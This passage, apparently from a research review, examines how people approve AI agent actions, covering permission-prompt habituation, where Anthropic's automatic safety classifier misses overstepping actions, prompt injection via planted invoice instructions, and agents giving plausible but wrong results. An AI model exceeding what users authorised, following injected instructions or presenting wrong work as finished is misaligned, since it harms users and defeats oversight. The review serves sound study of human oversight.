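It's hard to say whether people would do better on their own computers. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

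### Habituation within a session and over months

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is unusually direct evidence of habituation to agent prompts, but it comes from comparing different people, since each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random. If people who rushed were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the decline reflects that difference between people rather than the effect of repetition.

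The 17% is at least as worrying as the decline. Five out of six testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to get tired. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their normal work. If so, a break halfway through a session would help them catch only a small share of the dangerous commands they missed.

Habits can also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But improvements in the agents' code could also explain the pattern, and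 the study didn't measure the code's quality.

Programmers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

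Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. These habits are self-reported, and people who follow security news may be more aware of their own shortcuts. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect that office workers will read prompts more closely just because they have heard about past attacks.

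### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic acknowledges most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people are approving by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that. If 5 in 1,000 prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all prompts. A user who approves 97% refuses 30, and those 30 could include all five harmful prompts or none. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its own coding agent on both ordinary and dangerous requests. The reviewer approved about 99% of the ordinary requests, so it would look more careless than Anthropic's users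 if judged by its approval rate, but it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

The rise from 93% to 97% may reflect changes in the users and the commands rather than people becoming less careful. The figure also excludes actions that never triggered a prompt. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

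For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, which is another reason to be wary of tools that learn permissions from a user's past choices.

### Plans draw more objections than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, whereas most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. Wang and colleagues rank that format among the least informative ways to present a decision.

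Readability is only one possible reason for the gap. A plan usually appears near the start, when the user is paying attention and changing course is easy. It also contains many choices that a user might dislike. Someone who rejects a plan because it leaves out a step has improved the work but hasn't caught an attack. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans, and it didn't plant dangerous steps in any of them in its experiment, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps.

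Data from outside the company show a similar contrast. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. After about 46% of their prompts, users pushed back once the agent had finished, asking for corrections. People seem much more willing to judge a goal or a result than a step in between.

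Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is encouraging for people who can't read commands. It used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. One of its examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

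In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Evidence of success included passing tests and the user's own confirmation. A script could meet that standard and still send a company's ledger to a stranger, so the small gap doesn't mean accountants and programmers are equally good at spotting dangerous code.

The finance manager could read a plan to match March invoices against the ledger and send the auditor the totals. She would probably object if it also mentioned payroll. But the plan covers only the steps the agent lists at the start. If the agent later follows instructions planted in an invoice, the harmful step won't be in the plan she approved. Her approval protects her only if the software holds the agent to the plan, for example by blocking messages to anyone the plan doesn't name.

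### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

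That may be right, but people who approve every step have less need to interrupt, so the change of settings alone would cause some increase. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action.

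Watching works best for people who can follow what the agent is doing. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. If the finance manager let everything run as the experienced programmers do, she would lose the prompts without gaining the programmers' ability to notice trouble halfway through.

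### Where the classifier fails

Anthropic was justifying a product change, and the 89% applies only to commands it considered clearly dangerous. The classifier did somewhat worse in the engineering report, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be roughly half that or nearly twice as high. The classifier's false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees.

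Some of the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission. So people working on their own projects do catch some bad actions, and the tester study may understate how often this happens.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't necessarily authorise overwriting the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests, and that version let through 81% of the unauthorised actions.

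Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flagged each kind of session.

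In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models with the classifier on. With the extra safeguards off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded. Because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, the test provides little evidence about the classifier. It also had no human reviewers for comparison.

Yan's simulated day provides a small independent test of automatic review. A model flagged all seven actions that went beyond the assigned task and three of the 11 necessary ones, then let the participant decide on each flagged action. That would have cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but people still had to recognise which of the 10 to refuse.

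Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineering report called automatic screening "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. The tester study suggests that few people do, so careful review is more realistic for a few important decisions than for every prompt. Checking for mistakes about consent is a good use of that attention, because they depend on what the user meant. For example, a finance manager who told an agent to tidy the supplier folder knows whether she wanted last year's contracts deleted.

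## Scripts and formulas the approver cannot read

When an agent reconciles the finance manager's invoices, most of the work happens in a script or a column of formulas. She approves a command she can't read, then receives a readable table of figures. An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how people check such work. The participants missed most of the errors that produced no warning, even though they all knew some Python.

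### Code that looked finished

Each participant did six short programming tasks, such as adding up the bills of a gym's members. An agent wrote the code, which was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the check but contained a silent error. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the automatic check covered only basic functionality.

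People readily spotted the visible failures, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). The rate rose with self-rated Python skill, from 16.7% among beginners to 39.1% among intermediate programmers and 57.1% among advanced ones. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the rates for those groups come from about 2 of 12 and 8 of 14 cases. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

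The beginners could read and write simple scripts, which most accountants and nurses can't. If success depended on reading code, the trend might continue, and people who know no Python would catch almost nothing. But programmers also learn to try awkward inputs, such as duplicates and out-of-order dates, and an accountant may have a similar habit from her own work. The experiment can't show which of these skills mattered more.

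Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Time spent was a better guide. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of this difference must be a result of finding the error, since fixing it takes time.

The researchers planted these errors, but agents also make errors on their own. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero on a benchmark task. In 405 of them (70%), the agent returned a normal-looking but wrong answer. *MUSE* (2026) likewise found that data-analysis agents now rarely crash, but often present complete-looking results that rest on questionable assumptions or badly processed data.

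### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent error:

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required automatic one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

People resolved two more errors by other routes, at least one of them by reading the code directly.

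Very few people skipped checking altogether. More people failed at the second stage than at any other, mostly because they reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. One participant said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." In five cases, people produced evidence of the error but failed to see what it meant.

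An approver can refuse faulty work without repairing it, so the better figure for approvals is the 45% catch rate, which counts the 32 errors that people recognised or resolved by another route. The researchers don't report how often people doubted correct code, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent errors in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they more often recognised what they had found. Seeing their own misses may have taught them where to look, though practice with the tasks could have had the same effect.

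A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is suggestive at best.

### The refund test

In the billing task, the agent's code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silent error was that it ignored refunds too:

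Correct rule: total = approved charges − refunds

Faulty rule: total = approved charges

Suppose a member is charged $40 and then refunded $40. Her balance should be zero, but the faulty code gives $40. Anyone who understands refunds can see that this is wrong without reading the code.

Other reasonable tests would miss the error. A single $40 charge gives $40 under both rules. A $40 charge alongside a cancelled one also gives $40, because both rules exclude cancelled charges. A test exposes an error only if the correct and faulty rules give different answers, which here requires a refund.

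Nine of the 12 people who had this task resolved the error, the best result of the six. The other silent errors could also be exposed by a small test:

| Task | Silent error | Test that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in both spellings | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed second | 5 of 11 |
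| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | Readings listed out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Timetable | Merged back-to-back classes | One class starting as another ends | 1 of 12 |

A gym manager could describe each of these tests in her own words. She knows that a class ending at ten doesn't overlap with one starting at ten. Yet only one participant in 12 resolved that error, so people may not think of a test even when it is simple. The share who resolved each error ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

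A domain expert may choose better tests because she knows which cases come up and which cause trouble. Someone who processes refunds every week would probably think to test one. The study didn't examine this, since its participants were programmers working on a task about someone else's gym.

The same method would work on the double-counted credit note. The finance manager could give the script one invoice for $500 and one credit note for $500, which should leave nothing owing. If the script subtracts every credit note twice, the result is −$500.

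Her small test would not catch a fault in the data. If the supplier sent the same credit note in two files and the script read both, the script would pass the test and still get the March accounts wrong. To catch that, she would have to check the real output, for instance by comparing the number of credit notes with the supplier's own statement.

### Errors that don't show in the result

Testing the balances would not reveal that a script had also sent the ledger to a stranger. Salerno and colleagues studied people who work in software, and even they understood agents mainly through visible outputs and changes, and were less sure what happened to data behind the scenes.

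The approval prompt usually appears before the script runs, but the refund test requires running it. The finance manager could safely test the script on copies of a few files, with no internet access, but only if the product or her IT department has made that possible.

Checking a script's output is also of limited use when nobody knows the right answer. If a script forecasts next year's sales, the manager can't work out the correct figure by hand. She can reject an absurd forecast, but to judge a plausible one she needs to know how the script produced it, either from the code or from an accurate description of it.

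In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors such a description could reveal. They collected bugs from two AI models, translated the faulty programs into structured English, and had two experienced programmers judge whether each bug was visible in the translation. The programmers judged that 169 of 203 bugs from Claude Opus 4.7 (83%) and 156 of 191 from DeepSeek V4 Flash (82%) were visible. Most of the visible bugs were apparent from one line and a few lines around it.

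The remaining bugs involved details of Python, such as choosing the wrong library function or misunderstanding what a function returns. A domain expert would have little chance of finding these bugs in the description, although some of them might produce a visibly wrong result.

The 82–83% is an upper limit for lay readers, because an accountant may miss a bug that a programmer can see in plain English. But nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request was vague and the model made a plausible guess, such as filtering out records that the user wanted to keep. The accountant can best judge those bugs, since they depend on what she meant.

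### Analysts and business staff checking AI work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), 22 analysts at a software company checked analyses by an AI assistant. Half of the analysts worked mainly in spreadsheets, and one had never written code. The analysts could see the data, the code and a plain-language explanation. Most of the analyses contained an error. In one, the assistant had to count how many products customers had returned but counted individual units.

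In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts began by examining the assistant's procedure. Once they noticed a problem, they more often turned to the data. They caught some errors using ordinary knowledge. One analyst saw that a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. Another, who had no experience with Python, worked out how they would have done the analysis in a database and compared that with the assistant's explanation and comments.

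Familiar checks could also mislead. A finance manager wanted to check that a set of percentages added up to 100, which is normally a sensible test. But the assistant had calculated percentages that added up to 100 across the languages within each genre, when they should have added up to 100 across the genres within each language. The check would have passed despite this error, just as a single charge passes in the billing task.

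Another analyst used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then accepted the result because it matched, but both were wrong for the same reason. Gu and colleagues had warned everyone that there might be mistakes and had shown them one in a tutorial, so these analysts were probably more alert than they would be at work.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science looked for flaws in eight analyses of a television company's sales. They saw only plain-language explanations, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match the code. A note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

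The ten participants found many valid flaws, including technical ones, but none consistently. None of them spotted certain flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI searched for the best level of advertising and other spending, but only up to past levels. All ten missed this, although asking why a company couldn't spend more requires no knowledge of statistics. Most also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing staff presumably know about.

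Participants were better at criticising what was in the explanation than at noticing what was missing. This is a particular problem for approvals, because an agent that has overlooked something won't mention it in its summary. Some objections were also mistaken, such as one person's wish to use more data for testing a model than for training it, which is usually a bad idea. The study used an older AI model, but the flaws that remain in better models wouldn't necessarily be easier to see.

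*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) describes similar problems among scientists who program with AI. Some read the code line by line and others asked the model to explain it, but the logs still contained errors that users seemed to have missed. In one case, the code smoothed the data over a window twice as long as intended. The same code had a comment, "merge close bursts", that would have falsely reassured anyone relying on it, because the code didn't merge them.

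Even people who can read the code may not get more accurate answers when an AI writes it. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), 20 people who knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases, either wrote queries themselves or had an AI write them. The AI group finished about 31% faster, but its accuracy was 18 percentage points lower, though with so few people this difference could be chance.

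In ordinary use, many people barely check what the AI produces. In *TableTalk* (2025), people who built spreadsheets with an AI assistant did very little testing, and evaluators later found formula errors in the spreadsheets. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who create software by describing it to an AI, a third of whom had no training in programming. The untrained group was about as aware of quality problems as the professional developers, but it was the only group in which anyone reported never checking the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked it. These answers are self-reported, and the professionals may have exaggerated.

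*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) points out that AI may reduce typing slips in spreadsheets but repeat a wrong formula consistently. An error repeated in every row is harder to notice than a slip in one row, which often stands out from its neighbours. But the finance manager needs to test only one row to catch the repeated error, provided she picks a case where the right and wrong formulas give different results.

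### Which aids helped

Virk and Liu tested two changes to the explanations with 18 more marketing and sales professionals. They broke each explanation into clearly separated steps, and in half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. The separated steps seemed to help people notice one simple flaw, which was that the AI had tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Eight of nine people noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey, but groups this small could differ by that much by chance.

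Adding the alternatives brought the figure back down to four of nine, perhaps because they were technical and distracting. In other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though these weren't directly about the flaws. The alternatives may have encouraged people to think harder, but the results are too mixed to recommend showing them.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) examined dividing an AI's analysis into steps that a user can inspect and edit. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to an Excel agent called Pista. Pista pauses after each meaningful change, explains what it did and shows the formula, so that a user can check one formula instead of 500 cells. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, tried both Pista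 and an ordinary agent on financial tasks.

With Pista, participants explained the agent's work more fully and said they trusted it more. But they completed 53% of the subtasks, compared with 50% using the ordinary agent. The average number of issues identified per session was 2.12, compared with 1.75, and this count includes issues that Pista itself pointed out. Only six of the 16 participants used the display of the underlying formulas. One trusted Pista enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The researchers consider this trust well founded because people had watched the agent work. But the results improved so little that the trust could equally be the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their clearer display.

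Plans shown in advance have a similar weakness. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a planning feature that Microsoft has since added to its Excel assistant. The 24 participants generally preferred having the feature, but their finished workbooks were much the same with or without it. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only ten participants changed the first plan it proposed. People seem more willing to answer a specific question than to look for something to correct in a plan.

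The tasks, such as making a personal budget, had no single right answer, so the study couldn't measure how many errors people caught. The plans also left out low-level details. For example, the plan "subtract credit notes from each supplier's balance" would be correct even if the formula subtracted them twice.

The system built by Yuan and colleagues translates the code into English, highlights suspicious lines and asks the user about them. It then checks the technical details automatically. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the tasks. This large improvement comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the human reader contributed.

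A simpler aid is an example with a known answer. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) examined the descriptions of 878 cybersecurity "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular job. About 19% appeared to include an example or an expected result. Wen looked closely at six skills and found it easiest to devise a first check for the one with a sample output, while the others generally required reading the code. Wen didn't test this on users, and an example chosen by the skill's author may avoid the difficult cases.

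Before letting a script run on the March invoices, the finance manager can write down a few small test cases, including a credit note and a part payment, and work out the balances by hand. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the agent to write the tests instead. That saves time, but an agent that has misunderstood credit notes may well write a test that repeats the misunderstanding.

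## Pilots, doctors and teachers: wrong advice in the expert's own field

The finance manager can test a script on a few invoices because she knows how credit notes work. She also has some idea of what she owes each supplier, which ought to help her notice a wrong balance in the finished reconciliation. To test whether this kind of knowledge protects experts from errors, researchers have given pilots, doctors and teachers wrong advice about their own work. Experience reduced the damage, but the experts still followed much of the bad advice or failed to notice that it was wrong.

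### A false fire alarm

*Automation Bias*, a late-1990s study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots in simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. The study looked for omission errors (missing problems the system doesn't flag) and commission errors (following the system when it is wrong).

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes what appears to be the same research. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the crew alert message. The alert system then gave a false fire warning, and almost all the pilots shut the engine down.

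It made sense for the pilots to act on weak evidence of a fire, because an airliner can keep flying with one engine off, while a real fire could destroy it. But that doesn't explain why they acted against the other indicators, which they knew how to read. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may have played a part. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. A manager who comes back to a finished reconciliation is in a similar position, because the agent has gone through every invoice and she hasn't.

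Skitka's experiment with 80 students measured both how many problems people miss when an aid stays silent and how often they obey an aid that is wrong. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. For half of them, an automated aid announced when to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were. Those with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and 23% followed all six.

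These students obeyed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An employer who counted only total mistakes would see an improvement, and might not notice that people wouldn't have made some of the remaining mistakes without the aid.

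### Which remedies worked

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, with both responsible for watching the instruments. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some learned in training that they *must* check each instruction, rather than only that they could. None had a clear effect.

Training did help when Skitka explained the two types of error and how to avoid them. Students then followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation made no difference to omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the groups.

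The contrast makes sense, because a wrong instruction can remind people of their training, but nothing reminds them when the aid fails to mention a problem. For the finance manager, this suggests that training might improve her response to a prompt without making her more likely to look for mistakes in work that arrives without a prompt.

The students took the test right after the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last. They also weren't professionals, but a parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted among pilots working in pairs. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that experts were as prone to complacency as novices. It concluded that automation bias also affects both groups and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained students followed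 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Radiologists and physicians

Medicine offers a better test of subject knowledge, because a doctor can often tell from the case itself that the advice is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The AI suggested a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

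| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, experience more than doubled accuracy, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong. A hospital that reviewed its radiologists' work only on routine cases therefore could not tell which of them to rely on when the AI failed.

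A wrong category may be only one step from the right one, so it isn't necessarily a missed cancer. The AI was also simulated, with a high error rate of 12 in 40. It isn't obvious which way the high error rate affects the result. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so they might do even worse with a product that is rarely wrong.

The experiment compared wrong advice only with right advice, so part of the drop may come from losing the help that right advice would have given the radiologists. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, so wrong advice can be worse than none. According to the review, correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold.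 That figure must refer to the odds, unless the professionals were right less than a tenth of the time on their own.

The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Less experienced people may also gain more from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Much of the gain disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

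Doctors trained to use AI can still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

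| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The scores seem to be averages over all six cases, although only three contained bad advice. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the physicians chose the right diagnosis in only about 60% of them. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group read it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read it was therefore probably larger than the average effect.

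The trial can't show whether the course was useless, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. Its cases were also fictitious, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test.

Adding an explanation to an AI's answer may not help an expert check the answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations of the model's predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance. An explanation helps only if the reader can see what is wrong with it, which may take technical knowledge that a clinician doesn't have.

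### Evidence that contradicts the computer

Some errors become apparent only over many cases. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice such an error. An AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment, and the physicians decided whom to treat. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well, and equally well for both groups. In the second, it didn't work for anyone.

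The physicians followed the AI's classifications in both experiments and didn't use the available information to override them. Vinas and colleagues found that in the second experiment, the physicians didn't realise the treatment was completely ineffective.

The physicians' medical knowledge was little help because the treatment was made up. They had to learn from the results they saw, but the AI's labels gave them a reason not to rely on those results. The finance manager could face the same difficulty if an agent sorted suppliers into "reliable" and "needs checking". She might look closely only at the second group, and any errors she found there would seem to confirm the sorting.

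An expert with a good adviser has many more chances to reject correct advice than to catch an error, so doctors should not simply resist AI advice more. In *Tool to Teammate*, a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, the AI alone was 90% accurate, and clinicians working with it did about as well. The trial followed earlier research in which physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those physicians must have rejected some good suggestions, unless they failed to consult the model properly.

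### Teachers checking an AI's ratings

Most of the medical studies don't separate catches from false alarms, but Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) do in *EduPanel*. They built an AI system that rates teaching videos, then tested whether people with teaching experience could tell when its ratings were wrong.

Twelve university-educated people in Taiwan watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They first rated each video without help, from 1 to 5, on ten aspects such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. In a second round they saw an AI assistant's ratings and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong and told them to "verify, don't copy", but did not tell them that any ratings had been changed.

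Participants disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the 80 ratings that were about right. So:

d' = z(44%) − z(10%) ≈ −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

This is slightly below the 1.26 for the plainest approval screen in the ledger study, although the two tasks have little in common. Larger errors were easier to catch. The last column assumes a 10% false alarm rate throughout.

| Size of the planted error | Caught | d' |
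|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

A four-point error on a five-point scale means giving the top mark where the bottom one belongs, or the reverse. Participants let almost half of these errors pass. There were only 26 planted errors, so a few unusual ones could have shifted these percentages, but the trend is what one would expect.

The smaller errors may have been hard to catch because they looked like ordinary differences of opinion. In the first round, participants' ratings of the same aspect of the same video typically varied by about a point around their average, so an AI rating two points off might seem like one from a strict or generous colleague. The correct ratings were also debatable, since one researcher had settled them after reading the participants' ratings and the AI's comments. Participants who "missed" an error may sometimes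 have reasonably disagreed with that researcher.

This happens in accounting too. If an agent sets aside 4% of unpaid customer bills as unlikely to be collected, and the finance manager would have chosen 3%, she may accept the difference as a matter of judgement. That would be reasonable unless the agent got to 4% by misreading the payment records.

### Why noticing rarely changed a rating

Participants revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error, and 17% when it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their own ratings. In most cases this was probably the right response, because participants had already given their own ratings and had no reason to change them if they thought the AI was wrong.

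Participants missed the planted error in about 175 of the 312 judgements, but few of these errors did any harm. Only 17% of the revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved away from the correct rating and towards the planted one. Participants seem to have been protected less by their ability to spot errors than by having committed to their own ratings first.

The study can't confirm this, because every participant rated the videos alone before seeing the AI's ratings. A fair test would need a second group who saw the AI's ratings from the start. The result still supports the suggestion that a recruiter choose her own favourites before reading an agent's ranking. But participants also held on to their own ratings when the AI's were better. Where the researchers hadn't altered the AI's ratings, seeing them reduced participants' average error only from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and the drop was smaller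 when the researchers measured error against the participants' own consensus.

The experiment is better evidence about teaching skill than about subject knowledge, because the researchers excluded planted errors that participants could have detected only with knowledge from outside the video. One real error suggests how participants might have handled those. A biology video claimed that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the division that produces eggs and sperm, when in fact they do so before division begins. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

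Their "own field" was therefore narrower than it looked. Someone may be good at judging whether an explanation is clear without knowing whether it is true. An approver can face the same limit within a profession, such as when a payroll accountant has to check an agent's treatment of foreign tax.

### Errors in answers about the expert's own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) examines how experts judged AI answers on a subject they knew very well, their own papers. Ten scientists and engineers from a NASA research centre, with 10 to 45 years of experience, each picked three papers they had written. They asked an AI system 12 questions about the papers and commented aloud as they read the answers for the first time. They then went through the answers again with a checklist of errors that such systems make.

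| Type of error | Experts who mentioned it unprompted | Experts who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea but wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
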